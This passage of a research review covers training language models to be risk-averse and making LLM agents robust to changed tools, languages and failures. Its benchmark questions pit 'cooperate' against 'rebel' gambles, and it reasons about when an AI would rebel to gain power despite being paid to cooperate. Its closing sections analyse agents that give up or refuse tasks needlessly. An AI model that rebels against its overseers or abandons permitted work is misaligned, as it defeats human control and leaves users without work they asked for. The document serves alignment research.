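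Newer models are closer to risk-neutral in simple tests. Offered an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, which pays 10 on average, GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. The second value counts as neutral because the sure amounts rose in whole tokens. The newer models probably calculate the average payoff and choose accordingly, which would also explain why rewording the question hardly changes their answers. Claude Opus 5 is an exception, as it was more risk-averse and its valuation moved by up to 1.5 tokens when the layout of the choices changed.

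Five of the nine models also chose differently depending on who would receive the tokens. All five were at least as cautious for a person as for themselves or for another AI. Kimi K3, for example, valued the gamble at 9.60 tokens for itself and 7.76 for a person. Thornley and MacAskill want AIs to be cautious with their own resources and to follow users' wishes about the users' resources, which is almost the reverse.

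### From $100 to astronomical stakes

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether risk aversion learned at small stakes carries over to large ones. The team, which includes Thornley, built a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD. Training may use only gambles with prizes of up to $100, while test prizes can be as much as 98 orders of magnitude larger. Each question asks the model to imagine being an agent with its own bank account and to pick from a menu of gambles. At large stakes, a "cooperate" option offers a better chance of a moderate gain, and a "rebel" option offers a smaller chance of a huge one.

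They compared four ways of changing Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce worked answers that calculate the utility of each option with α = 0.01.
- Tie training does the same, but in some of the questions two or three options are equally good.
- DPO uses pairs of answers, one from the target agent and one from a risk-neutral agent.
- Activation steering leaves the model's parameters alone and adds a fixed pattern to its internal signals as it runs.

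Before training, the model chose the cooperate option in about 2% of the astronomical-stakes questions. The rate rose to about 70% with either supervised fine-tuning or tie training, 52% with DPO and 39% with steering. Zhang and colleagues replicated the effects on a smaller and a larger Qwen model, on Gemma-3-12B and on Llama-3.1-8B. In an earlier abstract, they reported slightly lower figures for the first three methods and said that steering worked poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama.

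Risk aversion learned at low stakes can carry over to enormous ones, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that it does not yet do so consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. A model that cooperates 70% of the time has only about a 3% chance of cooperating in all of ten independent choices of this kind.

This is extrapolation in the strict sense, because the prizes are far outside the training range, but little else changes. The questions keep the same form and state the probabilities, and the choices are hypothetical. A model that picks the safe option in a hypothetical question might still act differently if it had a real opportunity to gain power.

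Large stakes can also make the right answer easier to find. In one medium-stakes question, the first option has a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and otherwise gains $28,000. The second has a 22% chance of losing $70,000 and otherwise gains $890,000. With α = 0.01, the loss is so bad that the gains hardly matter, so the target agent picks the option with the smaller chance of loss. A model could answer questions like this by following that rule, without having learned any particular degree of risk aversion.

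### Training a character

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach risk aversion without using the benchmark's questions. They wrote a "constitution", a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements about the kind of agent the model should be. One is that money and computing power have steeply diminishing value for the agent, and another gives the formula with α = 0.01.

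The training works as follows:

1. The model, called the student, answers open-ended questions about decisions, for instance whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one.
2. A frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, has the constitution in its instructions. It calculates how probable each word of the student's answer would be if it were writing the answer itself.
3. Training adjusts the student to make its words more probable under the teacher, so that it comes to answer as if it had read the constitution.

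The 960 training questions included no menus of gambles with numerical probabilities. Dhoot and colleagues trained two Qwen and two Gemma models, each with 12 versions of the constitution. For comparison, they trained the same four models on the benchmark's low-stakes questions, using supervised fine-tuning, tie training and DPO.

They then changed the format of the questions in four ways. The model had to make the choice as part of a longer task, make it by issuing a software command, judge probabilities given only in words, or divide a budget freely between a gamble and a safe option. The table gives the share of answers that matched the target agent's. "Original menus" is the average over medium, high and astronomical stakes, and "changed formats" is the average over the four new formats.

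| Model and test | Untrained | Best character student | Supervised fine-tuning | Tie training | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, original menus | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, changed formats | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, original menus | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, changed formats | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-4-12B, original menus | 0.10 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
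| Gemma-4-12B, changed formats | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-4-31B, original menus | 0.14 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Gemma-4-31B, changed formats | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.51 |

On Qwen, character training did far better than benchmark training in the changed formats. Tie training did better than character training on both Gemma models, and supervised fine-tuning did better on the smaller one. The comparison is somewhat biased towards character training, because Dhoot and colleagues trained 12 character-trained students and picked the one that did best on the original menus, but trained each alternative only once.

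The constitution's content clearly affected the results. Gemma-4-31B scored only 0.19 on the original menus when the team trained it in the same way on an unrelated character, the curator of a small mineral collection. Wording the constitution as statements of identity, such as "I am risk-averse", also worked better on all four models than wording it as instructions about what to do in a given situation.

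### A preference or an answer format

A model that has learned only to choose from a certain kind of menu of options should fail when the menu is removed, and the Qwen models did fail this way after supervised fine-tuning. When asked to divide a budget, they typically answered in nine tokens and put everything into the gamble. None of the three benchmark-trained versions of the smaller Qwen model did noticeably better in the changed formats than the untrained model.

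The test setup may explain part of this failure. For Qwen, the worked answers put their calculations in a separate "thinking" mode, which Dhoot and colleagues switched off during testing. The Qwen models may therefore have learned to calculate in a mode that was unavailable in the tests. For Gemma, the calculations were part of the ordinary answer. The fine-tuned Gemma models still wrote out several hundred tokens when dividing a budget, and they transferred better to the new formats. Training on menus can thus carry over to other formats, at least when the model learns to show its working.

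The Qwen students show the opposite pattern, doing poorly on the original menus and extremely well elsewhere. The original menus came with instructions to think briefly and return only the chosen label, but the changed formats did not. When dividing a budget, the students typically wrote 2,500 to 3,900 tokens. They may have learned to work through the formula, as instructed in the constitution, and done poorly when instructed to think briefly. This can't be the full explanation, because the teachers scored about 0.85 on the original menus.

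A fifth set of questions checked the degree of risk aversion by offering gambles that the target agent would only just accept. An agent with α = 0.1 would refuse them all. Untrained models scored 1.00, because a risk-neutral agent accepts these gambles too. The test therefore detects only excessive caution, so a high score is informative only for a model that also refuses bad gambles.

The Qwen students meet both conditions. They scored 0.97 and 0.98 on the near-indifference questions while choosing the safer option in most of the others. They also usually put a sensible share of the budget into the gamble, typically 16%. This is good evidence that they learned something like the intended preference, or at least a general method for calculating which choices fit it.

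The larger Gemma student did not. It had perfect scores in three of the changed formats, but it scored 0 in the budget format because it never put anything into the gamble, and 0 on the near-indifference questions because it refused every favourable offer. Its typical budget answer was two tokens long. In these two formats, it had apparently learned to avoid risk without weighing it, much as the LessWrong critic had feared. The smaller Gemma student fell in between, scoring 0.59 on the near-indifference questions.

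The *Interim Research Report* suggests how such blanket caution could arise. It fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an older Gemma model, on 288 multiple-choice questions with a risky and a safe option. The training had mostly the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the model's activations, as in activation steering. A constant push towards safe answers could work in many formats, but it would not by itself help a model identify which gambles are worth taking.

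#### A taste for immediate reward

Character training also made the models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. The table gives the share of answers that favoured the immediate reward, averaged over the 12 risk-averse students.

| Model | Untrained | Risk-averse character | Risk-neutral character | Unrelated character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
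| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Training on the unrelated character produced part of the increase on Qwen but little or none on Gemma, so the risk-averse content seems to be the cause on Gemma. A plausible reason is that an immediate reward is also more certain. The side effect matters because the proposal relies on deferred payment for work that people cannot yet judge. If the discount rate were 50% a year instead of 10%, the payment due after five years would rise from about $633 to about $3,000.

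Most other changes were small or inconsistent, and scores on a general knowledge test barely moved.

### Aversion to risk and doubt about the odds

Even an AI with exactly the intended preference would compare gambles using its own probability estimates, and its utility function would not correct them. Suppose it estimates a 99% chance that a rebellion would succeed and a 95% chance that it would be paid. By the formula above, no payment would stop it from rebelling. It would rebel even if its real chance of success were only 60%, because risk aversion does not protect against this mistake.

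Under the earlier identity, a risk-averse agent can be described as planning for worse odds than it expects. The adjustment starts from the agent's own estimates and depends on how much each outcome is worth. The estimate of 99% would be adjusted by the same amount whether it came from a thousand similar cases or from a guess.

An agent that was pessimistic about its own estimates would behave differently. If it thought the true chance of a successful rebellion could be anything from 50% to 99%, it would plan for 50% and accept a sufficient payment to cooperate. But if it also thought the chance of payment could be as low as 40%, its worst case for cooperating would be worse than its worst case for rebelling, and it would rebel.

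The benchmark cannot measure this kind of doubt, because its questions give the probabilities as facts. The format that replaces numbers with words such as "likely" comes closest, but it makes the odds less precise without indicating that the evidence for them is weak. A more direct test would keep the stated odds fixed and vary their source. A cautious model would become less willing to gamble when told that the odds were a guess about a situation nobody had seen before, while a model that was only risk-averse would make the same choice whatever their source.

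## Language-model agents in changed environments

A language model acts as an agent when it does a task in steps, such as searching a website, running code or calling a tool, and reads the result of each step before choosing the next. A tool is a program that the model calls by name, with arguments such as a date or an order number. The tests of risk aversion changed the stakes and the wording of a question, but an agent's environment can change in many more ways, and can do so in the middle of a task.

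### What can change

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that this is the problem roboticists face when a policy leaves its simulator. They divide it into the same four parts:

| What differs from training | For a robot | For a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | noisy or badly calibrated sensors | typing errors, irrelevant text, another language |
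| Actions | motor delay, imprecise movement | duplicate or confusingly similar tools |
| Response to actions | wrong friction or mass | timeouts, error messages, incomplete data |
| Reward | goals that the simulator leaves out | fees and delays that training ignored |

They recommend domain randomization for agents too, but ran no training experiments themselves.

The three levels of shift also apply to language-model agents. Suppose an agent learned to process refunds in a simulated shop where up to one tool call in ten failed. A new refund request is interpolation, and a shop where four calls in ten fail is extrapolation. Renamed tools, a request in Chinese or a move from retail to air travel are unmodelled shifts if training never varied the tool names, language or industry. Most shifts that agents face are unmodelled, because few can be measured on a scale as friction can.

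Even a small unmodelled shift can lower an agent's accuracy. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) reports that renaming a tool from search_map_coordinates to lookup_location_latlong reduced accuracy from 29.3% to 24.1% before fine-tuning, and from 81.6% to 76.5% after 600 steps of fine-tuning. The drop was about five percentage points both times, so fine-tuning had not made the model less dependent on the name, although the drop was a much smaller share of the model's score after fine-tuning.

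A change of language can do more damage. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's tool-calling error rate rose from 13.5% to 28.5% when users wrote in Chinese instead of English, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in the arguments in Chinese where the program expected English. All five models in the study made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, although Igbo is surely much rarer in their training data. An agent that became more cautious as text looked less familiar would therefore have been more careful in Igbo than in Chinese, even though the models made more errors in Chinese.

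### Learning in one environment and acting in another

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one environment at a time and tested it in others. The environments were ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), WebShop (a simulated shop), Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (laboratory experiments described in text). Before reinforcement learning, the model learned from demonstrations in all of these except Sokoban.

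They also tried light randomization, adding irrelevant text, such as a remark that the wall is blue, to what the agent read in half of the training episodes. The table gives success rates in per cent in environments not used in the reinforcement learning. Where there are two figures, the second is for training with the added text.

| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
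| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5, 30.3 | 9.8, 11.0 | 10.0, 12.5 |
| WebShop | 17.0, 25.8 | – | 9.0, 11.8 | 13.8, 15.5 |
| Sokoban | 20.0, 20.8 | 34.0, 37.0 | – | 13.0, 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | – |

Without the added text, training in any one environment raised success there by 20 to 61 points but made the model worse in every other environment. The practical problem is therefore to limit how much existing ability the model loses in other environments. A robot policy usually has no such ability before training.

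Training in SciWorld hurt performance in other environments the least, followed by Sokoban, and training in ALFWorld hurt it the most. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how much the agent has to read at each step and how much planning a task needs. The text averaged 1,572 characters per step in ALFWorld and 2,851 to 3,114 in the other environments. They measured planning by the number of steps the model took, counting failures as 50, and this averaged 34 in WebShop and 42 to 44 in the others. Realism did not seem to matter, since training on Sokoban, an abstract puzzle, did less damage than training on the simulated housework in ALFWorld.

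Four environments are too few to establish either cause. The model also improved most in ALFWorld, so training there may have overwritten more of what it already knew. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained on Sokoban for twice as long, until the model's gain there exceeded its gain in ALFWorld. The model still did fairly well in WebShop, at 36.9%, but its success rate in SciWorld fell from 13.0% to 9.7%, about the same as after training in ALFWorld, so part of Sokoban's advantage had come from the model learning less in the shorter training.

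The added text is better evidence because it changes how much the agent reads without changing the task. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a starting model that had not learned from demonstrations. Across both starting models, the added text raised success in 11 of 15 comparisons and lowered it in three. But in 14 of the 15, the model still did worse than before reinforcement learning. The text was irrelevant rather than chosen to mislead, so adding it is domain randomization, not pessimism. It may also have worked as regularization by making it harder for the model to rely on quirks of one environment.

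Reasoning step by step before each action made a larger difference. With reasoning switched off, the model trained in ALFWorld succeeded in 1.0% of WebShop tasks instead of 30.5%, and the one trained in Sokoban succeeded in 9.2% of ALFWorld tasks instead of 20.0%. Success within the training environment sometimes rose without reasoning, which suggests that the model had learned shortcuts that worked only there. But several scores on Sokoban also improved without reasoning. Liu and colleagues switched reasoning off in both training and testing, so the results don't show whether it made the training generalize or helped the agent cope with an unfamiliar task during testing.

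Learning from demonstrations helped preserve performance in the environments they covered but reduced it in Sokoban, which they left out. After training in Sokoban, the success rate in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0% without demonstrations, but only from 38.3% to 34.0% with them. After training in WebShop, the success rate in Sokoban barely changed without demonstrations but fell from 14.1% to 9.0% with them.

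### Randomized tools and users

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 199 short tool-calling tasks and 22 ways of altering them, most of which were traced to bug reports from real software. Across 21 models, typing errors and rephrased text lowered accuracy by less than 5 percentage points. Duplicate or similar tools usually lowered it by 10 to 20 points, tool failures by about 30, and misleading names and descriptions by about 40. In one alteration of the last kind, the wrong tool's name ends in "Fast" or "Budget" although its description lists a higher cost, and the models tended to choose based on the name. Larger models were not reliably more robust. In one model family, tool failures lowered accuracy by 30 points at 8 billion parameters and by 40 points at 32 billion.

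Zhou and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 4,000 examples, with alterations drawn uniformly from 16 kinds. They left tool failures out of training to test whether the benefit would extend to them. They trained the control with the same algorithm on unaltered examples. The accuracies below, in per cent, are calculated from their reported scores and losses.

| Training | Unaltered tasks | Misleading names and descriptions | Tool failures |
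|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 60.8 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Imitation of unaltered examples | 59.8 | 15.5 | 2.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, unaltered examples | 63.8 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, altered examples | 64.3 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

The gain on misleading names is interpolation, since training included the same kinds of alteration. Training did not include tool failures, so the gain on those came from variety alone. Part of that gain may be undoing earlier damage, because reinforcement learning on unaltered examples seems to have made the model worse at handling failures than it was originally. Imitating unaltered examples did far more harm, perhaps because the model had learned only what to do when everything works.

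In a further test of such transfer, training on altered text and altered tool lists, but not on misleading names, raised accuracy on misleading names from 18.8% to 23.0%. Training on the same number of examples with misleading names included raised it to 30.3%. Training without misleading names thus achieved a little over a third of that gain.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, varied the difficulty as well. Their simulated users could be vague, inconsistent or long-winded, and their tools could fail or return wrong or incomplete data. Training started without this noise. Whenever the agent's success with noise came within 5 points of its success without it, the program added more, up to half of all attempts. These are average success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated food-delivery tasks, in per cent:

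| Training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Some noise, fixed difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
| Some noise, growing difficulty | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Training with noise in every attempt gave worse results than training with none, even on the noisy test. Similarly, a robot arm failed to learn to push a box when trained on a fixed, wide range of conditions. Most of the benefit came from including some noise. Increasing it on a schedule added only 1.5 points, which could easily be chance. The schedule also works in the opposite way to an adversary, because it makes the task harder only once the agent can cope. Some of the same researchers designed the noisy test, which used much the same kinds of noise as training, so the result is evidence about robustness to new tasks more than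 to new kinds of disruption.

### More weight on hard tasks

A worst-case objective would go further and concentrate training on what the agent handles worst. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried this on mathematical problems rather than on agents. Their baseline, GRPO, is a common algorithm that has the model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than the others. It gives every problem equal weight.

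The worst-case version groups problems by how often the model has recently solved them and gives more weight to groups with a high training loss, much as Sagawa and colleagues did with images. A separate version weights the groups equally but makes more attempts at problems in some groups than in others, averaging four attempts per problem. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH 500, a set of mathematical problems, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

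| Qwen3 model | Test | Equal treatment | More weight on high-loss groups | Attempts shifted between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | MATH 500 | 50.62 | 63.20 | 63.98 |
| 1.7 billion | GPQA | 26.39 | 29.29 | 27.72 |
| 4 billion | MATH 500 | 72.05 | 75.78 | 75.20 |
| 4 billion | GPQA | 35.54 | 40.88 | 38.51 |
| 8 billion | MATH 500 | 73.45 | 76.18 | 77.88 |
| 8 billion | GPQA | 42.25 | 43.81 | 43.31 |

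Training used only mathematics, so the science questions are an unmodelled shift. The reweighted models did better on them at every size, by 1.6 to 5.3 points, though using the best checkpoint of each run probably overstates these gains.

Protection against the worst case probably doesn't explain these gains, which look more like the result of training on well-chosen problems. Scores on familiar mathematics rose too, and there, shifting attempts between groups worked about as well as changing the weights. The extra weight also went mainly to problems at the edge of the model's ability. Weight on the very hardest problems would achieve little, because GRPO scores each attempt relative to the other attempts at the same problem. If all four attempts fail, their relative scores are all zero, and a larger weight leaves them at zero. The relative scores for any problem also average zero, so the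 loss built from them is a poor measure of difficulty.

Researchers who generate environments for agents have run into the same limit. *COvolve* (2026), which uses language models to write both environments and policies, notes that randomization often produces trivial or unsolvable tasks and that a return-minimizing adversary can make them too hard. Its remedy resembles Vinitsky and colleagues' population of opponents, but it keeps a mixture of policies instead, chosen to be robust across all the environments generated so far. *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026) lets a model redesign its own training environments and warns that the model may learn nothing if they are too hard. *SENTINEL* (2026) builds new training tasks from an agent's recent failures in using tools. All three focus training on weaknesses, but only *COvolve* does so through a contest between policy and environment.

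Zhou and colleagues' experiment could easily be adapted to test agents directly. One model would train on uniformly sampled alterations, and another would train with extra weight on the kinds it handles worst. Both would then be tested on tool failures absent from their training. A third model would serve as the matched-practice control, as in the hopper experiment proposed earlier.

### How far the comparison with robots holds

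As in robotics, variety in training helps language-model agents, some of the benefit extends to changes that training left out, and too much difficulty prevents learning. But unlike a robot policy trained only in a simulator, a language model has already been trained on an enormous range of text. This probably explains why typing errors and rephrasing did so little harm even to models trained on clean examples, and why randomizing them in training gained almost nothing. Randomization can help more with skills that are hard to learn from text, such as acting after a tool has failed. None of these training experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how much variety the largest models still need.

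The uncertainty set is also much harder to specify. A designer can protect a hopper against every friction from 0.5 to 1.1, but nobody can list every way a website might change. Zhou and colleagues' 22 alterations are a list of known failures, and new software will introduce others. A limit on KL divergence doesn't solve this, because it still leaves out errors that never occur in training.

If the designer does allow every tool to fail, the worst case is that all of them fail at once. Every policy then gets no reward, as in the sealed maze, so the designer needs to limit how many failures the adversary can cause.

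### Giving up, asking and carrying on

An agent whose tools have all failed can at least tell the user, which a hopper on a slippery floor usually cannot do. Stopping or asking therefore matters more for language-model agents than in most of the robot experiments, but it is hard for an agent to stop only when it should.

Zhou and colleagues' results show what needless stopping looks like. Their tool failures were always temporary, and the agent got full credit if its next call was correct. The reported rates imply the following outcomes in 1,194 such tests:

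| Outcome after the failure | Trained on unaltered examples | Trained on altered examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No further call | 380 | 240 |

Randomization made the agent more persistent. It gave up needlessly 140 fewer times, and about three quarters of that reduction became correct calls, but it also made 34 more wrong calls. The test doesn't penalize wrong calls, but in practice one might cancel the wrong order. The scoring also counts any reply without a tool call as a failure, so an agent that asked the user to check the password after an authorization error would score zero, although that may be the most sensible response.

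In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) made stopping part of training. In some episodes, retrying can work. In others, the program blocks one tool for the whole episode, so the agent has to find another route. In the rest, it blocks every route, and the agent should hand the task over to a person. Among calls to tools that aren't blocked, 40% are liable to fail at random, with at most five such failures per episode. The program picks the blocked route at random, so this too is average-case variation.

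A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on retail customer service and tested on 402 new retail tasks. In some tests, the agent's instructions included recovery notes that listed alternative tools, gave rules for retrying and stopping, and recorded how often each kind of error had been recoverable.

| Agent | Success with tool failures |
|---|---|
| Original model | 20.1% |
| Trained, without notes | 26.4% |
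| Original model, with notes | 36.9% |
| Trained, with notes | 40.8% |

Without failures, the original model succeeded in 64.3% of tasks, so the best combination recovered only about half of the loss. The notes helped more than the training did, but the program updated them after each task according to whether the agent had succeeded, which a deployed agent often would not know. What the agent learned about recovering from failures carried over to new domains weakly, if at all. Without notes, the trained agent gained 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a separate tool-calling test, and showed no clear gain in telecommunications.

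The training also did not reward the agent for stopping when a task was impossible. Completing a task earned up to 1, with a deduction for long episodes. An incomplete task earned at most 0.3, in proportion to the required actions the agent had carried out. An agent that stops after carrying out half of them gets 0.15. If it carries on with a 5% chance of success, where success earns 0.8 after the deduction and failure still earns 0.15, its expected reward is about 0.18. The reward therefore favours carrying on even when success is unlikely, unless the agent makes the same call four times, which reduces the reward to zero.

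Chen and colleagues left out a reward for stopping because they feared that the agent would stop too soon. A short calculation supports them. Let q be the agent's estimate of the chance that the task is impossible, s its success rate on possible tasks, and b the reward for stopping when the task really is impossible. Ignoring partial credit, stopping is worth qb and carrying on is worth (1 − q)s, so the agent should stop when

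*q > s / (s + b).*

With b = 1 and s = 0.4, roughly the best success rate above, the agent stops once it estimates a 29% chance that the task is impossible. If it refused tasks at that threshold, 71% of them would be possible. An agent with s = 0.2 would stop at 17%, so the reward makes weaker agents give up more readily. Lowering b to 0.4 raises the better agent's threshold to 50% but leads to more futile attempts.

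The same formula shows why a habit of stopping may not carry over to a new domain. An agent trained where it completes 40% of possible tasks learns a threshold that is too low for a domain where it could complete 80%, so it would refuse too often there. Its estimate of q may also be wrong if the error messages look different. Chen and colleagues warn that a rule for handing over tasks in one domain may transfer poorly to another. Their agent's rule for stopping came from its instructions, and they did not test whether it would stop at the right time without those instructions.

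Other researchers have studied models that decline questions beyond their knowledge or ask about unclear requests. Asking has an advantage over refusing, because a needless question usually takes the user a few seconds to answer, while a needless refusal leaves the whole task undone. A benchmark can measure this trade-off only if it includes someone who can answer questions, penalizes interruptions, and contains both possible and impossible tasks.
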